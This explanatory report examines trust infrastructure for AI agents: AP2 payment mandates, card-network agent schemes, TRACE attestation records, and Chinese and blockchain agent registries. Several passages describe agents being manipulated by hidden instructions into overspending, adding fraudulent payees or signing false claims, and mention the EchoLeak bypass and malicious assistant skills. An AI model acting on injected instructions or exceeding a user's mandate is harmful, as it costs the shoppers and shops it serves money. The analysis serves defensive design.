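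Someone must also vouch for the shopper's signature, and AP2 allows two ways to do this. In one, an outside issuer, perhaps the shopper's bank, vouches for a key on the shopper's phone. This would have let the airline in the flight example tell whose key had signed. In the other, the assistant's maker shows the shopper the terms and then signs on their behalf. That is simpler to set up, but every shop and wallet must decide which assistant makers to trust.

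### Visa's registry and Mastercard's chain

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with an earlier problem, telling a shopping agent from a hostile bot. In Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent adds a signature to each request, and the shop checks it with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the shop, or a company that runs its web traffic, looks the agent up in Visa's registry. A2A had no rule for which unknown callers to trust, and Visa supplies one by deciding which agents to admit.

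The agent can also send signed data about the shopper and the payment. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party description, the agent signs this data with the same private key. If so, the signatures show what the agent claims about the shopper, and a hijacked agent could sign false claims.

Mastercard's equivalent has two parts. Agent Pay registers and authenticates agents before they can transact, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and released in March 2026, records what the shopper authorised. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) sets out a chain of three signed layers for purchases the agent makes alone:

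1. The credential provider vouches for a key on the shopper's device, for about a year.
2. The shopper uses that key to sign the limits and to name the agent's key. This layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final order, in one part for the network and another for the shop. This layer lasts about five minutes.

The design closely resembles AP2 with an outside issuer, and the two are meant to work together. Mastercard acknowledges that software can enforce rules about the amount and the payee, but that a product's brand, colour or size is only "informational context".

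### What was running by December 2026

The two designs may become one standard, but they were still separate in April, when the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop specifications for agent payments. It will draw on AP2, contributed by Google, and Verifiable Intent, contributed by Mastercard. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes these contributions as a foundation for members to evaluate and develop further. Representatives of Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. A separate group, chaired by representatives of CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on phishing-resistant ways for people to authorise agents.

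EMVCo is a technical body that American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own together. On 1 September it released a draft framework for agent payments by card, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. The framework's "Intent Services" would let shops, banks and networks register a shopper's instructions and retrieve them later, for instance in a dispute.

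| Scheme | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature that identifies an approved agent | Published, for Visa's network |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registration of agents, and payments by them | Live |
| Verifiable Intent | A signed chain from shopper to order | Draft 0.1; Mastercard announced its integration into Agent Pay in March |
| AP2 | Signed mandates | Version 0.2 published, with sample code |
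| FIDO's specifications | A common standard | In development |
| EMVCo's framework | A shared record of the shopper's instructions | Draft; comments closed on 30 September |

Agents were buying things. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, writes that Agent Pay supports purchases in travel and retail. Shikiar also cites Visa's figures as evidence that agent payments went from pilot to deployment within a year. *Agent purchasing*, a page by the vendor KYE Protocol, describes a live pilot that Santander and Mastercard announced in March and called Europe's first complete payment by an AI agent.

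This is evidence that card networks can carry agents' payments, but much weaker evidence that mandates work, because an agent can pay by card without one. AP2's published samples use mock payment companies, so running them shows that the signatures fit together but not how a bank would treat them. Shoppers are also cautious about letting agents pay. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

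### Shoes for up to 120 euros

Suppose a shopper tells an assistant to buy a particular model of running shoe, in black or blue, from either of two shops, for no more than 120 euros including delivery. Under AP2, the purchase would go as follows.

1. The assistant turns the request into two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the product codes and the shops, and the payment mandate sets the limit. Both contain the assistant's public key, so no other program can use them.
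2. The trusted surface displays the terms. The shopper approves them with a fingerprint, and the shopper's device signs both mandates.
3. The next day, the assistant finds the blue pair for 118 euros. The shop signs the order, which commits it to the goods and the price.
4. The assistant signs two closed mandates. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the shop's order, so that nobody can attach the mandates to a different order.
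5. The credential provider checks that 118 is below 120 and that the shop is on the list, and releases a payment token.
6. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed and that the shoes are on the shopper's list. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The shop does not need to see the 120-euro limit, because the limit is in the payment mandate. This is good for the shopper, since a shop that knew the limit might raise its price to 120 euros. The shop therefore relies on the credential provider to enforce the limit. The shopper's bank may also see the payment mandate, but AP2 makes the credential provider and the network responsible for checking it.

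AP2 compares goods by product code, which works when the shopper names a model. If the shopper had only asked for "comfortable running shoes", the assistant would have had to choose the codes before asking for approval or leave the goods unspecified. A shop that can't tell whether an order meets the shopper's conditions may reject the mandate and ask the shopper to confirm the order personally.

### Who pays for the 180-euro pair

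Now suppose the assistant orders a pair at 180 euros. Who bears the loss depends on how that happened.

| What went wrong | What the mandates show | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant's choice; the credential provider checks the limit | The order is over the limit | Nobody, because the payment fails |
| The credential provider also skips the check | The shopper agreed to 120 euros | The shopper's bank at first; the final loss is unsettled |
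| The assistant types the card number into the shop's website, with no mandate | Nothing | Unclear |
| The assistant writes "200" as the limit and the shopper approves it | The shopper agreed to 200 euros | The shopper, unless the shoes go back |

AP2's real achievement is handling the first case. The signed limit is enforced outside the model, like the furniture shop's cap on refunds, and comparing 180 with 120 is simple arithmetic. An assistant deceived by hidden text therefore cannot get past the check, however persuasive that text is.

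In the second and third cases, the outcome depends on whether the shopper authorised the payment. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, and normally requires the payer's bank to refund an unauthorised one. It also lets payers reclaim certain card payments if they had not agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. Either rule might help the shopper, but the directive does not mention AI agents. A signed limit of 120 euros would give the shopper a strong argument. Without one, the bank could argue that the shopper gave the assistant the card and must accept the result.

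American law has a similar gap. Legislators, who had human agents in mind, capped a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a charge may not count as unauthorised if the cardholder gave someone apparent authority to make it.

After refunding the shopper, the bank may try to recover the money from the shop through a chargeback. The shop usually bears the loss for ordinary online fraud, but if the shopper passed an extra check such as 3-D Secure, the loss generally moves to the bank that issued the card. A valid mandate could shift the loss in the same way, but neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent provides for that, and both leave dispute resolution out of scope. Mastercard's draft describes dispute liability as "ambiguous". Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* reports that an earlier version of AP2 had an illustrative table of who might be liable, including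 for a wrong choice that the user had or had not approved. Version 0.2 has no such table and leaves the decision to the networks, offering evidence that "helps payment networks establish accountability and liability principles".

The fourth case is the most uncomfortable because every signature is valid and counts as evidence against the shopper. Any claim against the assistant's maker would depend largely on the terms of service. The shopper could still return the shoes, because EU consumer law allows returns of most online purchases within 14 days, though the shopper may have to pay the postage. That right would not cover a concert ticket or a flight.

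The assistant could also order two pairs at 118 euros at the same time, one from each shop. AP2 forbids an agent to use one mandate for overlapping orders, but a hijacked agent might ignore the rule. The credential provider sees both requests and may reject the second, but AP2 doesn't require it to. This is still better than the flight example, where each airline saw only its own sale. Requiring the rejection would prevent the double purchase whenever both orders went through the same provider.

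### What the signatures leave open

A valid set of mandates proves that somebody with the shopper's key approved certain limits and that the order fell within them, but not that the assistant chose well. For example, the same shoes might have cost 85 euros at the other shop on the list.

It also doesn't prove that nobody manipulated the assistant. As with the flight, hidden text could steer the assistant to the more expensive shop without breaking any condition. AP2 claims only that the worst case is "strictly bounded". That is a fair claim for one purchase, but an attacker who gains 30 euros from each of 10,000 shoppers would still make 300,000 euros.

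Manipulation is more dangerous before the shopper signs, because the assistant drafts the mandates. A deceived assistant could add a fraudulent shop to the list, and the only safeguard is the shopper noticing the unfamiliar name on the screen. Many people won't notice it, particularly if they approve several screens a week. The trusted surface can also belong to the same app as the assistant, so the shopper may depend on one company both to draft the mandates and to display them.

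Attestation might show that the assistant's software was unmodified. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), an Internet-Draft that proposes checking an attestation before releasing funds, states that no deployed system does this yet.

The mandates offer some privacy. The shop sees only the conditions that apply to its order, and other companies handle the sensitive card data, so the assistant never needs it. But the assistant still has the shopper's address, shoe size and whatever else came up in conversation, and a mandate does not limit where the assistant sends this information.

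### Several schemes and one small shop

A small shoe shop might have to recognise Visa's approved agents, verify AP2 mandates and accept Mastercard's version too. AP2's documentation warns that separate schemes would raise costs for merchants and hurt small businesses most. Having assistant makers sign for their users would add to the work. If 50 companies offered assistants, the shop would have to decide whether to trust each one, whereas a credential from the shopper's bank could work with any assistant.

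The designers have tried to limit the work for shops. A shop can leave the verification of mandates to its payment processor, and its web host can check Visa's signatures. Legal Context Protocol describes a feature of Agent Pay that passes a verification code through the ordinary card fields, so the shop doesn't have to change its software. Most small shops will probably use these protocols through a setting in software they already rent. Relying on processors introduces a new common-cause failure, since a mistake in one large processor's checks would affect every shop that used it.

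Competition between the networks is also milder than the number of schemes suggests. Visa and Mastercard co-own EMVCo and jointly lead FIDO's payments group. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that they are also working with the payment company Ant International to make agent protocols interoperable. Each company still has reasons to prefer its own design. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* notes that donating the protocol helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field. Visa would gain if its approval became the usual test of a good agent, because assistant makers would then need it.

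Even a single technical standard would not be binding by itself. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* stresses that nobody has to adopt the draft. The networks could later make some of it a condition of accepting their cards, a power that NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation lack.

### Outside the card networks

The mandates themselves could transfer to other fields fairly easily. AP2 allows new kinds of mandates and conditions, and suggests its authorisation model could have wider uses. For example, a patient could sign a mandate that lets an assistant send only vaccination records to one travel clinic before Friday. The hospital could check the recipient, record type and date before releasing anything.

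The rest of the card system would be much harder to copy. A wrong card payment usually involves a small sum, and the bank can reverse it. Networks and banks also earn fees on every purchase, which pay for fraud checks and refunds. If the assistant sends a psychiatric record to the wrong company, nobody can reverse the disclosure, and there is no set price for the harm to the patient. The United States has a shared agreement for exchanging health records, TEFCA, which admits networks and binds them to common rules. It could be a starting point for admitting agents, but it has no equivalent of a chargeback.

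Government-backed identity could supply another part. McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026) reports that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European project, see the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. The hospital could use a wallet to verify that the patient signed the mandate, but this would not settle who compensates the patient if the assistant later misuses the records.

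Business contracts vary more. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026), Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, expects the same approach to cover corporate purchasing. It probably could for a 400-euro order of printer paper on a company card. A three-year supply contract would be harder, because a clause on exclusivity or late delivery may do more harm than the price, and no product code captures whether such a clause is acceptable. The two companies would have to agree beforehand on what a mandate means and who is bound when an agent exceeds it, so every pair of companies would again need a separate agreement. An online marketplace could spare its members that work if it admitted the suppliers, held the payments and settled the disputes, but it would then be something like a card network itself.

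## TRACE: a common record of what an AI system ran

A payment mandate records what a shopper agreed to, but not which software handled the purchase. Similarly, the furniture shop can show its bank a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid, but the bank can't tell whether that rule was switched on last Tuesday, when the shop refunded $40 for a broken lamp. The shop's logs can't prove that it was, because the shop keeps them and could have edited them.

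TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for a signed record that the bank could check for itself. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, had contributed the specification. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi. The shop keeps its existing controls, and the TRACE record is evidence of which ones were running. OPAQUE cites the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as showing that written policies do not prove which controls were in force, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026).

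### Remote attestation, step by step

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a program has to decrypt the data to use it. Whoever controls the machine can then read the data or change the program. Confidential computing also protects data while a program is using it, usually with a trusted execution environment (TEE). RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a TEE as an isolated environment that keeps its memory encrypted even if an attacker has compromised the operating system.

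Suppose the shop runs its refund checks inside a TEE. The TEE isolates the program, but an outsider such as the bank can't tell from that which program is inside, so the chip also has to produce evidence. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) calls the shop's server the "attester", the bank the "relying party", and whatever examines the evidence for the bank the "verifier".

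1. As the server loads the program, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. Changing one character of the program would produce a different hash.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The signed statement can include a fresh random number from the verifier, which stops the shop from reusing an old one.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's published keys.
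4. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that the approved program should produce.
5. The verifier reports the result, and the bank decides what to do about it.

A computer often does this in layers. The built-in startup code measures the next program before launching it, that program measures the operating system, and so on. The bottom layer has to be very hard to alter, because if it is altered, none of the later measurements can be trusted.

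### Six standards in one record

Each of the six standards that TRACE combines supplies a different part of the record.

| Standard | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures) | The roles of attester, verifier and relying party |
| EAT (Entity Attestation Token) | The envelope, and the format of the claims inside it |
| EAR (EAT Attestation Results) | The format of the verifier's verdict |
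| SPIFFE | The workload identity of the agent |
| SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) | A record of how the software was built |
| SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) | A log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones |

The project's PyPI page, *TRACE v0.1*, also lists MCP and A2A as sources for the record of tool calls. EAT is already on the internet's standards track, but the June version of TRACE relied on a draft of EAR.

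Attestation starts with a finished program and cannot show where it came from. SLSA adds this information by having the build system issue a statement identifying the source code it used and the file it produced. The sample TRACE record claims SLSA level 2, at which a hosted build service signs that statement. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their malicious versions with stolen publishing credentials, so an installer that required a signed statement from LiteLLM's own build service would have rejected those files. But if the attackers had altered the source code before the build, the malicious program would have come with a genuine statement.

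### One refund, field by field

*cMCP (Confidential MCP)* documents a gateway, also written by OPAQUE's developers, that sits between an agent and its tools and produces these records. The agent sends every tool call to the gateway, which checks the call against written rules and then allows it, blocks it or blanks out part of it. At startup, the gateway includes its own code, rules and settings in the hardware measurement, so an administrator who later swapped in looser rules would change the hash.

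When the customer complains about the lamp, the shop's agent makes two tool calls, one to look up the order and one to issue the refund. The record might contain the following.

| Field | Content for the lamp refund | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and time | The refund agent's name; Tuesday, 14:05 | The shop's identity service and the gateway's clock |
| Model | Maker, version and a hash of the weights | The company that hosts the model |
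| Runtime | The type of chip and the measurement | The chip |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether they were enforced | The gateway |
| Data class | "Confidential" | A label, presumably set by the shop |
| Tool transcript | Two calls, and a hash tied to the detailed log | The gateway |
| Build provenance | Who built the software, and a hash of it | The build service |
| Appraisal | The verdict and the verifier's address | The verifier |
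| Transparency | The address of an entry in a public log | The log's operator |
| Key | The public key for checking the record's signature | The gateway |

The policy field is the most useful to the bank. If the shop shares its rules, the bank can compute their hash and compare it with the one in the record. The bank must also check the enforcement mode, because in "advisory" mode the gateway logs a forbidden call but lets it through. The gateway blocks such calls by default, but the quick-start instructions use advisory mode to make the first run easier. A hurried company might leave it on, and its records would still carry valid signatures.

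The model field is weaker evidence for this shop. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, writes that the gateway's records currently show which tools the agent called, what the policy decided for each call and which rules were loaded. The shop's gateway cannot measure a model that runs on another company's servers. It can copy the model name that company gives, but an outsider would need attestation from the company to confirm which weights ran.

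The transcript omits some details to protect privacy. Its entries give the tool, the data class and the decision, so the bank would see that the rules allowed a refund, but not that it was for $40. By default, the gateway produces one record per session, not one per call. If the shop kept a session open all day, a single record could cover hundreds of complaints.

### Valid records of bad decisions

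A valid, hardware-backed record shows that a genuine chip measured a particular gateway with particular rules, and it shows how those rules applied to the listed calls. It also links the agent's name, the stated model and the data class to that run. This is much better evidence than a policy document, because the shop can't temporarily loosen a rule and later deny it.

The record does not show that the rule was wise. It would be just as valid if the shop had capped refunds at $10,000. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) adds that a record does not prove a model's decisions correct, safe or lawful. If a customer used hidden instructions to get a refund for an undamaged lamp, the record would still be valid as long as the refund stayed under the cap.

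The gateway can also apply a good rule to false information. If somebody changed the price in the order record from $40 to $400, a refund of $400 would satisfy the rule. Siddique lists extending attestation to the tool's own reply as future work.

The reference values also need an independent source. If the shop supplies both the program and the hash that the verifier expects, a match shows only that the shop ran the program it intended to run. If malicious code entered the program before anyone computed the reference value, attestation would confirm that the malicious version was running. Someone other than the shop has to inspect the program behind the hash, which takes far more work than comparing two hashes.

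An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running gateway may change the gateway's behaviour without changing the measurement taken at startup. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, therefore combines evidence about the machine and the software image with evidence about how a program behaves while it runs. By default, TRACE's gateway accepts an attestation as fresh for 24 hours.

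Finally, the gateway can record only the calls that pass through it. A thief with the shop's refund token could call the payment system directly and leave no TRACE record. The shop can prevent this by having the payment system accept refund requests only from the gateway, but that is an ordinary access control that TRACE does not supply.

The launch publicity went further, with the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit promising proof of "what an AI agent decided". Siddique, who launched TRACE at the summit, gave the narrower account of tool calls and rules a month later, and his account is more reliable.

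### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation replaces trust in the shop with trust in the company that made the chip. A bank that accepts a record from an AMD server relies on AMD to guard its signing keys and to write sound firmware. Siddique concedes that verifiable evidence narrows the set of parties one has to trust but "does not reduce that set to nobody". One flaw in a popular chip could also cast doubt on the records of thousands of companies at once.

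Some attacks exploit such flaws to infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. According to TRACE's documentation, the format does not protect a TEE against them. Other attacks need physical access. Siddique cites researchers who extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker with one of these keys could sign a report about software that never ran.

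The designs assume the attacker is remote or a rogue administrator, not someone with physical access to the machine. This suits a shop that rents its servers from a large cloud provider, because the shop's staff can't easily get at the hardware. The bank then has to trust the provider's staff instead. A company that keeps its servers in its own building offers weaker evidence, because it has the physical access needed to forge a report about itself.

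### Cost, and systems without suitable hardware

The shop could rent suitable machines from Microsoft, Amazon or Google instead of buying special chips. The labour may cost more than the machines, especially if the shop adjusts its refund rules every week. Each change to a rule or to the gateway's code produces a new hash, which somebody has to approve and send to every verifier before the next check.

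Without suitable hardware, the gateway can run in a software mode meant for development. It still signs its records, but no chip backs them. PyPI's *cMCP* warns that anyone who holds a software signing key can reconstruct a valid-looking log afterwards, so the bank is again relying on the shop's word. The project rates another option, a security chip called a TPM, as giving medium assurance.

Large models usually run on graphics processors. TRACE's first version allowed for evidence from NVIDIA's H100, but the gateway's support for such chips was still only planned. Getting hardware evidence from customers' own assistants is harder, because some will run on old phones or laptops that lack suitable hardware. A shop that required this evidence would turn those customers away, but accepting software records instead would let a fraudster choose the weaker option.

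### Downloads and deployments

The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE from PyPI within ten weeks. That count doesn't establish that even 1,000 companies use it, because automated build systems can download the same package every time they run, and a developer can download it just to try it. LiteLLM would pass 135,000 downloads in roughly 80 minutes at the rate PyPI estimated for it.

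Siddique offers a better sign of technical progress. By late July the project had tested its verifiers on genuine evidence from an AMD-based machine at Microsoft and an Intel-based one at Google. These tests show that the checks can work on real hardware, but not that any bank or auditor accepts the result. The gateway's documentation still calls it a "Developer Preview" and warns of possible breaking changes.

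Plans for which organisation would host the project have also changed. In June its developers planned to submit TRACE to the Agentic AI Foundation. In July OPAQUE (2026) said it had contributed key ideas to a working group at CoSAI, and the August announcement named CoSAI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements. The Linux Foundation governs the specification, but CoSAI's role is now unclear.

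Other proposals combine the same components differently. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an Internet-Draft, uses RATS and SCITT for records of agents' conversations. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a record of agents' actions and puts an independent "Evidence Custodian" in charge of the log. Shared components should make it easier to translate between these formats, but a verifier built for one will not automatically accept records in another.

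### Who profits from proof

OPAQUE launched the standard with a new version of its commercial platform, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance*. OPAQUE has raised $24 million at a $300 million valuation. AMD and Intel make chips that can sign the evidence, and Microsoft rents out machines that contain them. None of the five named developers is a bank, insurer or auditor, the kinds of organisation that would have to accept a record as proof.

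Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says anyone may produce the evidence with free tools, but "being the authority that vouches for it at scale is commercial". Siddique compares this to web certificates, which have an open format but rely on trusted issuers. Siddique acknowledges that a commercial authority could bring back the concentration that an open format is supposed to avoid, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer.

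These interests don't make the signatures harder to check, and a large bank could run its own verifier. The furniture shop probably couldn't, so to check the records of every unfamiliar assistant that asked for a refund, it would have to find an authority to do the checking and decide whether to trust that authority.

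## Why no common trust framework exists yet

Whichever of the following schemes the furniture shop adopted, it would still be guessing when a stranger's assistant asked for $40.

| Scheme | Layers covered | Binding or voluntary | Who checks | Who bears losses | Works between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SAIF | All four, for AI-specific risks | Voluntary | The company itself | Not covered | No |
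| AI Controls Matrix | All four | Voluntary | The company or an auditor | Not covered | Partly, through supplier questionnaires |
| NIST SP 800-53 and planned AI overlays | All four | Binding on US federal agencies | Assessors | Not covered | Only through programmes such as FedRAMP |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | All four | Voluntary | The company or an assessor | Not covered | Partly, as a claim to customers |
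| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Mainly data and model | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 | Usually the maker | Left to other laws | Partly, through the maker's declaration |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI, not a particular layer | Voluntary | An outside auditor | Not covered | Partly, as a certificate for a process |
| OAuth and SPIFFE | APIs and infrastructure | Voluntary | Each company's servers | Not covered | Only where companies already trust each other |
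| MCP and A2A | APIs | Voluntary | Each operator | Not covered | For messages only |
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes | APIs, for payments | Card rules bind network members | The network | Card rules, with gaps for agents | Yes, for purchases |
| AP2 | APIs, for payments | Voluntary | Credential provider and payment companies | Left to the networks | Yes, for purchases |
| TRACE | Infrastructure and tool calls | Voluntary | A verifier | Not covered | Yes, if both sides accept the verifier |

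The schemes that cover all four layers mostly work only within one company. Those that work between companies cover one or two layers, and often a single kind of transaction. Almost none of the schemes cover losses. Only the card networks have detailed rules about who pays, and they wrote those rules for purchases that people make themselves.

### Six obstacles

People mean different things by trust. A shop that asks whether it can trust an assistant may want to know who runs it (identity), what the customer allowed it to do (authority), how it will act when a web page tries to mislead it (behaviour), or whether its software is what its maker shipped (runtime state). An assistant can pass three of these tests and fail the fourth. According to Sharif's IETF draft, current practice conflates such questions, and the proposed scales for rating agents show the same problem. Level 1 in Sharif's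 draft is one step above an unsigned agent. In *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another individual IETF draft, Tier 1 makes an agent eligible for financial transactions, and an agent can qualify by proving control of an internet domain, which a fraudster can also own. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) recommends giving each network of agents a profile with several dimensions instead of one score. This obstacle is institutional and will probably shrink with time, since the parties mainly have to agree on vocabulary.

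A technical obstacle is that nobody can yet certify how an agent will act in a situation its testers did not foresee. The EchoLeak attack, for example, got past defences that Microsoft had built for that kind of attack. Hu and Rong (2025) add in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that an agent can correctly prove it followed a policy even when the policy is harmful. They would put an agent back on probation whenever its model changes. But a trust framework can work without a perfect test of behaviour. Card networks can't certify that a shopkeeper will stay honest, so they limit the damage and decide who pays for it.

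On the open internet, no one can admit or expel an agent. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people extend with downloadable "skills". Researchers found that 12% to 20% of the skills in its repository and similar ones were malicious. Riley concludes that somebody has to list the trustworthy ones, and that the institutions to do this are missing. Riley's organisation has an interest in this conclusion because it runs a registry for companies that handle personal data, but the institutions are indeed missing.

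Without a common framework, some companies can still enforce rules for agents on their own platforms. According to Tome's *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now* (2026), Amazon's terms for sellers and developers have required agents since March 2026 to identify themselves and to stop when Amazon tells them to. Amazon can enforce this because sellers need its marketplace. The furniture shop could copy the terms, but a dishonest assistant would lose little by ignoring them. This obstacle is institutional, although the number of agents makes it harder to overcome. According to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, it is doubtful that anyone could still register every agent in one global inventory. Registering the companies that make agents would be more manageable.

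Unsettled liability is also an institutional problem. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* points out that electronic signatures and click-through agreements were designed on the assumption that a person was on the other side, acting at human speed. The gaps in payment law show the consequences, even though payments are the best-regulated case. Courts and insurers may settle some questions as disputes reach them, but a ruling in one country won't bind companies in another.

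Drafts overlap mostly because the field is new. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) cites protocols or frameworks from Anthropic, the Linux Foundation, IBM and Cisco. *InterSAGE* (2026) lists four earlier proposals for a trust layer, including Microsoft's AgentMesh, and then presents its own as the "first trust-native protocol suite". "ACP" can mean Agent Communication Protocol or Agent Client Protocol, and "AIP" is the name of both one of the four proposals and a new Chinese protocol. The products also keep changing. A company that had built its MCP login around automatic registration learned in July 2026 that it should stop using that method.

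The sixth obstacle, differences between governments, may grow over time. The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance, and the EU regulates AI systems as products. China has started with a register of agents.

### China's agent standards

In June 2026 China released GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how agents connect. They cover architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. In *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says it guided a state standards institute and more than 70 companies in writing the series. The ministry argues that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs.

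Under the Chinese system, an agent's operator applies to a registration provider. The provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend the agent or revoke its registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

A shop in Hangzhou that used this system would know which registered agent was asking for a refund, which A2A doesn't guarantee. If the agent cheated, the shop could report its code, and the provider could cut it off. The shop still wouldn't know whether the customer had authorised the new bank account, and the ministry's explanation contains no rule about who bears a loss. SESEC, a European standards office in China, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that standards on auditing and on trade between agents are due to follow.

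The documents are guidance for now. SESEC reports that China's standards authority plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot projects, so every agent operating in China may soon need one. Three government bodies also called for putting such standards into practice in a policy on agents published on 8 May (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). The analysis site Geopolitechs notes that the policy also discusses platforms for registering agents, and reads it as planning for a future internet on which AI systems deal with each other directly.

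China has therefore begun to build the admitting authority that the other schemes lack, but only for its own market. A travel assistant that books hotels in Lyon and Shanghai might need a Chinese code for the Shanghai booking and a different credential for the Lyon one. SESEC thinks it highly likely that China will propose its protocols to international standards bodies. That could lead to a shared standard, but it could also lead to a long contest, because a government that controls a mandatory register gains influence over which agents may operate, and NIST lists American dominance among the aims of its own agent initiative. Companies have more freedom to cooperate than governments do. Huawei, for example, helped write the Chinese series while belonging to the Agentic AI Foundation.

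### What trust could rest on

Hu and Rong sort the possible grounds for trusting an agent into six kinds. Each would help the furniture shop decide whether to trust the assistant when it asks for $40, but none is enough on its own.

- A *brief* is a credential from someone else, such as a certificate that the assistant's maker passed an audit. It is only as good as its issuer, and it may outlast the good behaviour it describes.
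- A *claim* is the agent's description of itself, such as an A2A card. Claims are cheap and easy to update, but a fraudster can write one as easily as anybody else.
- A *proof* is cryptographic evidence, such as a signature or an attestation. It could show that the assistant ran unmodified software, but the lamp might still be in perfect condition.
- A *stake* is money that the operator loses if the agent misbehaves. Somebody has to detect the fraud and judge it, and a thief will happily give up a $20 deposit to gain $40.
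- *Reputation* is a record of past dealings. An assistant could make fifty honest requests for small refunds and then cheat on a $900 sofa, while an honest newcomer would have no record at all.
- A *constraint* limits what the agent can do, whatever its intentions. The shop could send refunds only to the card that paid for the lamp. This prevents the theft but also turns away an honest customer who has closed that account.

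Hu and Rong recommend combining them according to the risk. Claims and briefs would be enough for reading public information, small reversible payments would need signed requests and narrow permissions, and dangerous actions would need proofs, larger stakes and sometimes human approval. They analysed designs but did not test the combinations. Still, the advice is sensible, and the lamp case suggests starting with constraints, because the shop has much less reason to care who is asking if the refund can only go back to the original card.

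### A register without a gatekeeper

*ERC-8004* is a proposed standard meant to supply several of these grounds without a central authority. It is built for Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared ledger that no single company controls. It describes a choice of safeguards that get stronger as the value at risk rises, from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. Anyone can list an agent in one register, clients can leave feedback in a second, and a third is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work.

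*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all registrations and feedback on three blockchains from the launch in late January until 13 May 2026. It found more than 170,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one service that others could contact.

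The feedback was also unreliable. Owners may not rate their own agents, but they can get around this rule by using another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than a third of a cent on Base. Even honest reviewers' scores were hard to compare, because one reviewer might be rating reliability and another the share of tasks completed.

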